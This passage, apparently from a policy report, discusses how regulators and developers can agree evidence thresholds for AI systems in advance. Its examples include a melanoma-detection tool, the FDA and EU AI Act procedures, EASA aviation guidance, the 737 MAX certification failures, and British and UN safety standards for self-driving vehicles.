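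The limit is looser for patients with darker skin because it is hard to find enough melanomas in this group to test. It would be unjust for developers to treat it as permission to miss more melanomas in these patients. The plan could therefore keep the earlier rule that a gap of more than three percentage points triggers a review, and require data collection to continue after deployment until a 5% limit can be tested for this group. If the separate sample has to include stored photographs, the regulator would need evidence that they resemble those taken by family doctors.

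The trials unit should wait until follow-up is complete, then count the first 364 melanomas in order of photograph date. Missed melanomas are diagnosed later than referred ones, so a sample that stopped at the 364th confirmed diagnosis would contain too few misses.

No plan will cover every event. For example, a camera maker might withdraw a lens halfway through the study. The plan should name the person who can approve amendments and allow them only while neither the developer nor the regulator knows the results.

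### Procedures that already exist

Several regulators already discuss evidence with developers before a decision, but only some of what they agree has legal force.

| Procedure | Timing | What it produces | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation certification basis | early in certification | the list of rules an aircraft must meet | binding |
| FAA issue paper | during certification | a recorded position on a disputed or novel question | does not itself change the rules |
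| FDA Pre-Submission | before a study or application | written feedback, often with a meeting | not binding |
| FDA agreement on a study plan | before the study | a written agreement | binding, with an exception for new scientific issues |
| FDA predetermined change control plan | with the application to sell a device | permitted future changes and their tests | part of the authorisation |
| MHRA AI Airlock | during development or assessment | joint testing and published findings | gives no approval |
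| EU AI sandbox | before market entry | an agreed plan and an exit report | assessors must take the report into account |

In the United States, an aircraft's certification basis normally consists of the rules in force when the manufacturer applies. If those rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA can add a *special condition*, a binding rule for that design, usually after inviting public comment. An issue paper records the problem, the FAA's position, the manufacturer's position and the conclusion. EASA's equivalent is the Certification Review Item. Both documents show who agreed to what if someone questions the decision years later.

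The FDA's Pre-Submission process for medical devices is quicker and less formal. A developer sends the agency its proposed study and specific questions, and the agency aims to answer in writing within 70 days, at no charge. It intends to stand by its answers unless new information raises an important issue about safety or effectiveness. US law also allows a binding agreement on a study plan, such as the one MelaFind's maker had. The FDA can depart from such an agreement only if the developer consents or a substantial scientific issue emerges.

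The FDA's 2025 credibility framework is draft guidance for AI models that produce evidence about drugs, so it would not cover the lesion tool. In its seven steps, the developer defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, assesses the model's risk, writes a plan for showing that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. Risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model is used to decide which participants in a drug trial can go without overnight monitoring for a life-threatening side effect. If nothing else informs that decision, the model's risk is high and the FDA expects stronger evidence. The FDA encourages developers to discuss the plan with it before carrying it out.

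A predetermined change control plan lets a developer update an AI device without a new application. It describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the lesion tool's developer might expect to support new phone cameras. The plan could require testing the tool on photographs of 93 melanomas taken with each new camera, with at most one miss allowed. Passing would show a miss rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence. Letting patients take their own photographs would fall outside the plan, because it would change who uses the tool and in what conditions.

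The *EU AI Act* (2024) also allows for planned changes. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system can require a new assessment, but the definition excludes changes that the developer planned in the initial assessment. A developer who lists future cameras and their tests at the start may therefore avoid a second assessment.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, started the AI Airlock in 2024 as a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised scheme in which developers test a system with a regulator before fully releasing it to the market. Its pilot covered five products, including a tool that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. In 2025, the MHRA published reports on problems such as fabricated answers, explanations for doctors and monitoring after sale. Other developers can learn from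 these reports, but five products is a small number for a market the size of the UK's.

Under the AI Act, a developer and a national authority agree a *sandbox plan* that covers the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. The plan could easily include a threshold and a pass mark. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. Assessors must take the report positively into account, but it is not a certificate. Developers who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines under the Act, but they remain liable for any harm they cause.

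The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, gives each member state until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, so there is little record yet of exit reports under the Act. Norway's data protection authority has published exit reports from an earlier sandbox. One covers a hospital tool that predicts heart failure from electrical recordings of the heart, and discusses how the tool might perform worse for some groups. These reports mainly explain how data protection law applies. A report on the lesion tool would be more useful to a later assessor if it also listed every test, including the failed ones, with how many melanomas each included and how many the tool missed.

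### The European Union's legal route

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring an evidence plan. Article 9(8) requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Neither Article 9(8) nor Article 15, the accuracy rule, sets a number or confidence level, or requires developers to agree these with a regulator. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's introductory text, adds that accuracy should reflect the state of the art and that developers should declare performance in the instructions for use. This helps buyers compare tools but does not tell them which result is good enough.

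Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that, in most cases, developers may assess their own high-risk systems if they keep detailed technical documentation. The developer of software that ranks job applicants, for example, could decide that a 15% error rate is acceptable and test against that figure the same day. The threshold would be "prior defined". An authority could later object that it was inappropriate, but by then the software might have rejected thousands of people.

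The lesion tool would probably need an outside assessment, because it is a medical device. The Omnibus confirms that this assessment follows medical-device law and must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards. Manufacturers of high-risk AI products may use that option only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

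The outside assessor is usually a notified body. It can explain what evidence it expects, but EU law bars it from consulting for companies it assesses. A developer who wants help designing the study therefore needs a sandbox or an adviser who will play no part in the decision.

#### Standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised European standard gives developers more certainty, but the presumption of conformity starts only after the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an annex to each standard will then show which clauses correspond to which requirements. Developers may also prove compliance without using the standard.

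The accuracy standard will probably leave the threshold open. If it does, the lesion tool's developer could choose a lenient miss rate, follow every procedure for measuring it and still claim the presumption. An assessor could challenge the choice, but would have no official number to cite.

The accuracy standard has become hard to trace. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identified it as prEN 18229-2, as did ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a project page from Serbia's standards institute that gives 6 January 2026 as the closing date for comments. But in July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a draft on transparency. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a catalogue entry, now describes the first part of the series as a standard on logging. The standards committee seems to have reorganised the series. The Luxembourg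 data sheet's list of major drafts includes one on evaluating computer vision, which may help the lesion tool's developer, but no general one on accuracy and robustness. Developers should therefore check a draft's subject rather than rely on its number.

Other standards are further along. The quality management standard failed to win enough support in its enquiry, but Luxembourg now lists it as published, under the number EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC expected the Commission to publish the reference to it later in the year (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). A draft standard on risk management, the subject of Article 9, went out for enquiry in May.

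#### Later dates

Delays like these are one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text before adoption, cites late standards and late national arrangements for supervision and assessment. The final amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What happens |
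|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | deadline for national sandboxes, and for the Commission to specify where equivalent product law can replace AI Act duties |
| 2 December 2027 | high-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as recruitment and education |
| 28 January 2028 | deadline for existing product assessors to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | high-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
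| 2 August 2030 | deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones |

In its 2027 decision, the Commission may limit AI Act duties for the lesion tool where medical-device law already protects patients at least as well. A developer writing a plan now should therefore record which law each item is meant to satisfy, so that a change in one law doesn't make the whole plan obsolete.

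The amendments also give developers a reason to sell early and then put off improvements. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. A developer could start selling the lesion tool to private clinics in July 2028 and avoid the Act's high-risk duties until it changed the design significantly, though medical-device law would still apply. The delayed improvements might include ones that would find more melanomas.

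### EASA's proposal for aviation

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, so the EU has to build similar requirements into aviation law. EASA made its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes the proposal as a set of general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and by 10 September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026.

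Meanwhile, applicants can use EASA's concept papers. Issue 02, published in 2024, gives guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA can refer to it in a project's Certification Review Item. This shows developers early what the agency is likely to expect, though EASA warns that the guidance does not guarantee approval. A proposed Issue 03, published in June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3, which is advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. Comments closed in August.

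EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. It suggests that a tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. The same principle could reduce the evidence needed for the lesion tool if a dermatologist examined every photograph before seeing the tool's answer.

In its September paper, EASA also favours early, non-binding technical discussions to "avoid late surprises". It suggests asking whether an AI model performs at an appropriate level, so the applicant and the authority still have to agree what that level is.

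### How agreement failed on the 737 MAX

Early discussion can produce a bad agreement. Boeing and the FAA worked together for years on the 737 MAX, but investigators later found serious faults in their assumptions, hazard classification and division of work.

In the 2018 and 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a false reading from one sensor activated new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail surface. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond to this kind of problem within four seconds. Boeing therefore assumed that the crew would correct a false activation before it became dangerous, and classified the failure as "major" rather than "catastrophic". According to Indonesia's 2019 investigation report on the Lion Air crash, this classification spared Boeing a more rigorous analysis of how the failure could occur. As a result, the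 sensor was examined less closely.

Boeing had evidence that the assumption might be wrong but did not share it with the FAA. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic.

The simulator tests that supported the classification were also too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the movement of the tail surface but not the sensor failure that would cause it. The test pilots therefore did not face the vibrating control column or the false airspeed and altitude warnings that the same failure would produce. In the accidents, crews had to work out what was wrong with several alarms going off at once.

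Boeing then increased the movement that MCAS could command at low speed from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. According to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, Boeing did not send certification documents describing the increase to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they had not known about it.

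The FAA delegated checks to Boeing's own employees, which made such gaps harder to notice. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

An evidence plan could guard against these failures by listing every assumption that lowers a hazard rating or relaxes a test, along with the evidence for it and the person responsible for checking it. The regulator should review those assumptions itself, even if it delegates routine checks. Any design change that affects one of them should reopen the rating and be reported to everyone who relied on it. The US Congress adopted part of this approach in December 2020, when it barred the FAA from delegating findings of compliance for certain critical features until the agency had reviewed the assumptions about human behaviour.

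The developer of the lesion tool might assume that family doctors will overrule it when a mole it has cleared still looks suspicious. The tester should check this by observing ordinary appointments, including some that follow months in which the tool has usually been right. Asking doctors to review 50 photographs in a quiet room would be a poor test, because they would know that some of the answers were wrong. The plan should give no credit for doctors' corrections until there is evidence from ordinary appointments.

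### Arguments for and against early agreement

Early agreement can prevent expensive mistakes. Regnström and colleagues (2010) studied applications to sell new drugs in Europe and found that companies that followed the regulator's scientific advice succeeded much more often than those that received advice and departed from it. Asking for advice made no clear difference by itself. The finding does not prove that following the advice caused the success, since well-run companies may both follow advice and develop better drugs. A regulator may also be inclined to approve studies designed the way it suggested. Even so, a developer has good reason to find out what the regulator will not accept before recruiting 18,200 patients.

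An agreement also stops the developer from loosening the limit after a bad result, and the regulator from demanding a stricter one because the company has become unpopular. Publishing the agreement strengthens both commitments, because doctors and patients can see whether someone has changed the limit.

EASA's 2024 concept paper includes examples from joint projects with companies, such as a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. Other developers can use these examples without paying for a similar project, although a small company may not have the resources to do everything they describe.

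Critics worry most about *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without bribery, officials who spend two years helping to design a study may become invested in its success, and they usually hear far more from the developer than from patients. Another risk arises when the regulator delegates checks to the developer's own employees, who may come under pressure at work. The House committee's report describes a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did checks for the FAA perceived undue pressure. The survey covers only one company, and employees who felt pressure did not necessarily give in to it. But it shows why a promise of independence is not enough when the developer controls an employee's pay and promotion.

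The best remedy is for one team at the regulator to advise on the plan and another to decide whether the evidence meets it. Patients' representatives should see the proposed thresholds before anyone signs, and the tester's payment should not depend on the result. These measures take time and money, and they cannot remove every shared assumption, since experts on both teams may have trained in the same hospitals or worked for the same companies.

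A rigid agreement could also force the regulator to accept an inadequate test, for example if researchers discover halfway through a study that a common phone camera hides pale melanomas. But if the regulator can withdraw whenever it likes, the agreement is worth little to the developer. The US exception for a substantial scientific issue is a sensible compromise, provided that a senior official gives written reasons and the regulator publishes them. Even when the pass mark is fixed, the regulator has other options, such as restricting who can use the device, as the FDA did with MelaFind.

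Expertise is a harder constraint, because few people understand medical evidence, machine learning and statistics well enough to negotiate such a plan. They would not have time for detailed meetings with every developer. A regulator can save time by publishing a standard plan for a common product, such as a melanoma detector, and discussing only departures from it. It should reserve longer reviews for systems that can cause serious harm or rely on unusual assumptions.

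Large firms will usually find consultation easier, because they have specialist staff and can wait months for an answer. Access to a sandbox can also be commercially valuable. Cornelli and colleagues (2020) found that firms entering the UK's sandbox for financial technology went on to raise about 15% more capital than similar firms that had not entered. Investors may be treating admission as a sign of official approval. The EU's sandboxes partly offset large firms' advantage by giving small companies priority and generally charging them nothing.

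Even with free advice, developers still have to pay for a clinical study. A health service could help by keeping a secret collection of representative photographs with confirmed diagnoses and testing any developer's tool on it at cost. It would have to limit repeat attempts and add new cases regularly, because even a pass or fail result gives developers some information about the collection.

Some developers will never get a meeting with the regulator, and many who assess their own systems under the AI Act will not want one. They could instead deposit a dated evidence plan with an independent registry before testing and publish the results later. An authority could then check whether the developer had chosen the threshold before seeing the results, though this would not show that the threshold was appropriate.

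## How Britain and the UN chose to judge self-driving vehicles

A clinical study can check whether the lesion tool meets its limit before clinics use it. Regulators of self-driving vehicles have no equivalent check, because serious crashes are too rare to appear in a trial of ordinary size. Britain and the United Nations have both spent years on this problem. Both now compare the vehicle with a "careful and competent" human driver, but neither has defined that standard numerically.

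### From three standards to one phrase

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a vehicle to drive itself on public roads only if it can do so safely and legally. The Secretary of State for Transport decides this with the help of a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, the principles are meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles.

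The Act followed a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Commissions considered three standards for how safe a vehicle should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents, or safer than the average driver.

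A vehicle can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose that drunk, distracted and law-breaking drivers drive 5% of all miles and have 40% of all crashes. The remaining, careful drivers drive 95% of the miles and have 60% of the crashes, so their crash rate is 63% of the average. A self-driving car with 20% fewer crashes per mile than average would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful drivers.

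Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about everything else. The Commissions therefore recommended that ministers choose the standard. The government at the time proposed the careful and competent standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

The department asked again in 2025. Some respondents thought the "careful and competent" standard was too low for a machine that never gets tired. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. That is a weak argument for the standard they preferred, because the responses didn't produce a clear definition of it either. People in public workshops found the phrase ambiguous and described good driving as a set of behaviours rather than a crash rate.

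### Ten principles and no number

On 17 June 2026, the department published a draft statement that follows the workshops' approach. It has ten principles, nearly all about how a vehicle behaves. The right-hand column below lists something a tester could count for each principle, but none of these measures is in the draft.

| Draft principle, shortened | A possible measure |
|---|---|
| 1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code | red lights run, per 10,000 red lights |
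| 2. keep control of the vehicle | unintended lane departures, per 1,000 miles |
| 3. predict, detect and respond to hazards | late braking, per 1,000 pedestrians who step out |
| 4. adapt to road and weather conditions | minutes spent too close to the car ahead, per hour of rain |
| 5. behave predictably | hard braking for no reason, per 1,000 miles |
| 6. improve road safety for all | injuries to each group, per million encounters |
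| 7. interact safely with all road users | overtakes too close to a cyclist, per 1,000 overtakes |
| 8. interact safely with emergency services | ambulances delayed, per 100 encounters |
| 9. stay within design limits | closed roads entered, per 1,000 closures |
| 10. take account of the territory | British signs misread, per 10,000 signs |

As written, the principles are properties rather than specifications. Two testers could watch the same drive and disagree about whether the vehicle behaved "in a predictable manner". But a standard based on behaviour can contain numbers. For the eighth principle, a regulator could allow a vehicle to delay at most 1% of the ambulances it meets. A tester could check this at 95% confidence using the zero-failure rule, which would require 299 encounters without a delay.

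Other bodies are trying to make "careful and competent" more concrete. Britain's driving-test and vehicle certification agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard based on drivers good enough to start training as examiners.

The department also considered a numerical standard, such as a stated percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It rejected the idea for four main reasons:

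- British deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
- A sound benchmark is hard to set, because safety varies between types of road and official statistics may miss some collisions.
- Problems with some police forces' data make local comparisons unreliable.
- Collision figures arrive only after the Secretary of State has to decide on authorisation.

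The consultation closed on 9 September. In October, the trade body techUK wrote in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department would analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement. techUK supports specifying behaviours rather than numbers. The government does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework, so there is still time to add numbers.

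### How many miles a number needs

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how much driving a numerical safety test would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American road traffic at the time caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate at 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

*n* = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

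A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Even cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. Injuries are much more common, at about 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same rule requires only 3.9 million miles.

Britain records roughly half as many deaths and injuries per mile as that, so the test distances there would be about twice as long. For a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, a test on deaths would take more than a century and a test on injuries less than two years. A car that caused 80% fewer injuries than average would have a 55% chance of passing the injury test. If the regulator allowed two injuries and made the fleet drive about twice as far, that chance would rise to 87%. The department's first reason is therefore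 convincing for deaths but much weaker for injuries.

British fleets are not yet producing even this evidence. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that a licensed safety driver sits behind the wheel. Those miles test the car and driver together, just as a trial of the lesion tool with a nurse would test the tool and nurse together, so for now evidence about driverless operation has to come from abroad.

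### What Waymo's figures can show

Most of that evidence comes from Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. The consultation paper cites a peer-reviewed Waymo study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver through January 2025. The study found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It could not have shown a reduction in deaths, because at the national rate a fleet of average safety would have had about 0.6 expected deaths over that distance and a 54% chance of none.

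Waymo has since published figures for about 271 million miles in five urban areas up to June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply that Waymo had about three such crashes when human drivers would have had about 58, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

Waymo's 271 million miles do not settle how its death rate compares with the national rate, even though the total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and the national death rate includes rural roads, which differ from the streets where Waymo mostly drives. The zero-failure rule also assumes that the system does not change, but Waymo has updated its software many times. A regulator would also have to decide which deaths count. Waymo's comparison disregards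 fault, so it would include a crash in which a speeding driver hits a stopped Waymo and kills someone in a third car.

The human benchmark needs as much scrutiny as the robotaxi crash count. Waymo does the analysis itself and supplies the mileage, while the crashes come from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo compares the result with human crash rates on roads other than motorways. Police records miss many minor human crashes, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing. If police recorded only half of these minor crashes and a robotaxi company reported all of its own, a fleet with the same minor-crash rate as human drivers would appear to have twice their rate. Overestimating the missing crashes would make the fleet look safer than it is.

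*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes two earlier comparisons that help test the result. One covered 7.1 million miles and corrected for vehicle type, road type and missing reports. It found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, so the size of the improvement depends on which crashes are counted. The other used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Waymo also had 90% fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance, so its advantage does not come mainly from having newer cars. Waymo provided data for the insurance study too.

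Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The institute analysed about 50 million driverless miles in four cities and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers. In Austin, though, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, which a single national target could have hidden.

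### How the other reasons hold up

These benchmarks all include people who were drunk or texting, so none of them represents a careful and competent driver. This matters most when a fleet is only slightly better than average. In the earlier example, careful drivers had 63% of the average crash rate. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes than average would easily beat them, even if the benchmark were badly wrong. For a fleet with 30% fewer, the result would depend on the benchmark, because it would be safer than the average driver but not as safe as the careful ones.

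The draft also leaves developers to solve the problem that the department found too hard. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use data from similar places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. If a developer can assemble such data, a public authority could too, and could publish it for everyone. If nobody can assemble it, the principle rules out most comparisons.

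Unreliable local records are an obstacle because fleets start in particular cities, although the department thinks the faults hardly affect national trends. Serious injuries and insurance claims would probably be safer to use than minor collisions, because police miss fewer serious injuries and claims data doesn't come from the police.

The delay in collision data is a good reason not to use a crash target as the entry test, but it does not rule one out for later monitoring. The Act already requires the Secretary of State to report every year on how the vehicles perform, including whether they make the roads safer. Unless ministers set a threshold in advance, they will decide what counts as safer after seeing the results.

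### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. The rules come in two versions because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, such as the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. Both versions use what Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the "safety case" approach, instead of "a single, bright-line performance metric".

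A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Here the main claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer might support it with a narrower claim, for example that the car stops for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. The evidence could be 100,000 simulated encounters, 200 on a test track and records from road trials. An assessor would then look for gaps, such as a lack of tests at dusk.

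UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the other main duties. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management system, its procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents. The manufacturer must also show that its test environments are credible. In the pedestrian example, it could repeat some simulated encounters on the track. If the simulated car needed two metres less to stop than the real one, the 100,000 simulated successes would be much weaker evidence of safety. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor and report how the vehicles perform, and each vehicle must store safety data.

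In minutes of a March meeting included in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. This makes sense because the rules cover everything from small cars to buses and heavy lorries, and one fixed test could hardly suit them all. A fixed test would also give developers a known target to tune their vehicles for.

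The disadvantage of "no unreasonable risk" is that it has no threshold. The regulation also requires a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but two national authorities could still study the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions. UNECE is preparing guidance with examples to reduce such differences. Some definitions are still unsettled. In May, experts considered whether "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, but they postponed the question.

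Critics also object to relying on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of the 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence, reports this objection from some respondents. They compared the approach unfavourably with how regulators license drivers and medicines. An authority can partly meet this objection by choosing some of the tests itself and agreeing pass marks beforehand, as in the evidence plan for the lesion tool.

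### Behaviour tests and outcome targets

Testers can examine behaviour and crash rates together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, testing Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had only six of the 14 behavioural competencies they tested, and it crashed about once per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. They also found previously unknown dangerous situations. Both methods showed that the system was very unsafe, and neither needed millions of miles, because showing this takes far less driving than showing that a system is very safe.

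The two methods can give different results for a better system. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its motorways after several incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a construction zone, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. Waymo had already recalled 3,900 cars in June because a software problem could make them drive into construction zones. Its excellent crash record on surface streets was little evidence of how its cars would handle closed motorway lanes. A test of the ninth British principle, on staying within design limits, might have caught the problem if the tester had included motorway roadworks.

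A crash target also leaves out harm to people who are not near the vehicle. If a driverless vehicle delays an ambulance and the patient dies as a result, crash statistics do not count the death. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Some had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances.

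| | Behaviour test | Outcome target |
|---|---|---|
| What it detects | dangerous driving in chosen situations, before anyone gets hurt | crashes from any cause, including causes nobody foresaw |
| What it misses | rare combinations outside the test; whether good behaviour reduces injuries | near misses and blocked ambulances; deaths, while mileage is low |
| How a developer could game it | tune the vehicle to known tests | add easy miles, or hand control to a person just before a crash |
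| A possible remedy | random situations that the developer has not seen | separate targets for each type of road; count crashes soon after a handover |

A fleet can substantially lower its crash rate by adding easy miles. A fleet with ten crashes in 10 million city miles has a rate of one per million. If it then drives another 10 million miles on quiet roads and crashes once, its rate falls to 0.55 per million, although its city driving is no safer.

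The behavioural approach is weakest in its assumption that good driving will lead to fewer injuries. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to improve road safety overall. This is plausible for human drivers, whose crashes often result from carelessness, but a self-driving vehicle can drive smoothly and give way to others for months and then fail to recognise an overturned lorry, a situation that a driving examiner is unlikely to test.

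### Risk to each group of road users

An overall improvement can also leave some people worse off. The sixth draft principle asks vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Clinch and Chamberlayne report in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous* that officials especially wanted views on this principle and the seventh. The two lawyers want the sixth to require "active steps" to minimise risk, whereas the draft only asks vehicles to "seek" to do so. But stronger verbs would not make the principle easier to check. None of the organisations that answered the 2025 call for evidence classed itself as a disability group, so the department also lacks advice from some of the people the principle should protect.

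To check whether the principle is met, someone has to define the groups, the unit of exposure and the meaning of "disproportionate". Waymo's comparison over 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. Cyclists benefited less than pedestrians, but their risk did not rise, so on a natural reading this would not breach the principle. The figures don't show whether children or wheelchair users benefited as much as other pedestrians.

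Per-mile rates can mislead here too, because a fleet that avoids streets with cycle lanes will hit few cyclists. A rate per encounter with a cyclist would be fairer, and the vehicle's own sensors could count the encounters. Researchers could calculate the same rate for human drivers with roadside cameras or instrumented cars on the same streets.

Regulators who lack mileage data can still compare the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files American crash reports, but the method cannot measure crash rates. Suppose a city's crashes fall from 1,000 to 200 and those involving cyclists fall from 50 to 25. The cyclists' share rises from 5% to 12.5% even though cycling has become safer. A change in share is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that risk has increased.

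Testing each group takes a lot of driving. Suppose human drivers in a city injure one cyclist per five million miles, and the regulator wants 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is not more than 50% higher. Ten million miles without such an injury would be enough. A fleet that was 80% safer for cyclists than human drivers would have a 67% chance of passing this test, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 14% chance. To give the equally safe fleet an 80% chance, the regulator would need a test of about 160 million miles that allowed up to 36 injuries, which would take the 100-car fleet 32 years.

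A regulator can get an answer much sooner from behavioural measures. The Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 miles per hour. If each of the 100 cars overtook ten cyclists a day, the regulator would have about 30,000 overtakes in a month, enough to tell a 2% rate of close passes from a 3% rate. It could compare the cars' rate with that of human drivers on the same streets.

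### Joining the two through monitoring

The regulator can use monitoring after deployment to validate the behavioural measures. If cars with more close passes later injure more cyclists, it has grounds to keep using that measure. If injuries are unrelated to close passes, it should look for a better one. This requires the regulator to collect data on both close passes and injuries from the start.

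Some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence wanted the law to make companies report near misses, and several wanted it to make them report every incident. Some asked the government to define a near miss first. Without a definition, a company that reports conscientiously would look more dangerous than one that doesn't. A definition could combine hard braking with the distance to another road user, and inspectors could check a random sample of the vehicles' stored data for unreported cases.

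A British authority could then authorise a vehicle in stages. It would first set pass marks for the behavioural tests and keep some of the test situations secret. A vehicle that passed could enter service in a fleet of 100. The fleet would have a published limit of two injuries over roughly 16 million miles, the longer of the two injury tests above. The company could expand the fleet only if the fleet stayed within that limit. The authority would test the death rate later, when fleets in Britain had driven enough miles. Serious behavioural failures, such as entering a closed road or blocking an ambulance, would trigger a review even if nobody was hurt.

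At 5 million miles a year, the first stage would take more than three years, which companies would probably consider too slow. The regulator could shorten it by accepting some evidence from abroad, if the company showed that the same software behaved similarly in both countries. It could also allow a larger first fleet, but that would expose more people to a system whose safety on British roads was still uncertain.

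## Applying the method to general-purpose AI models

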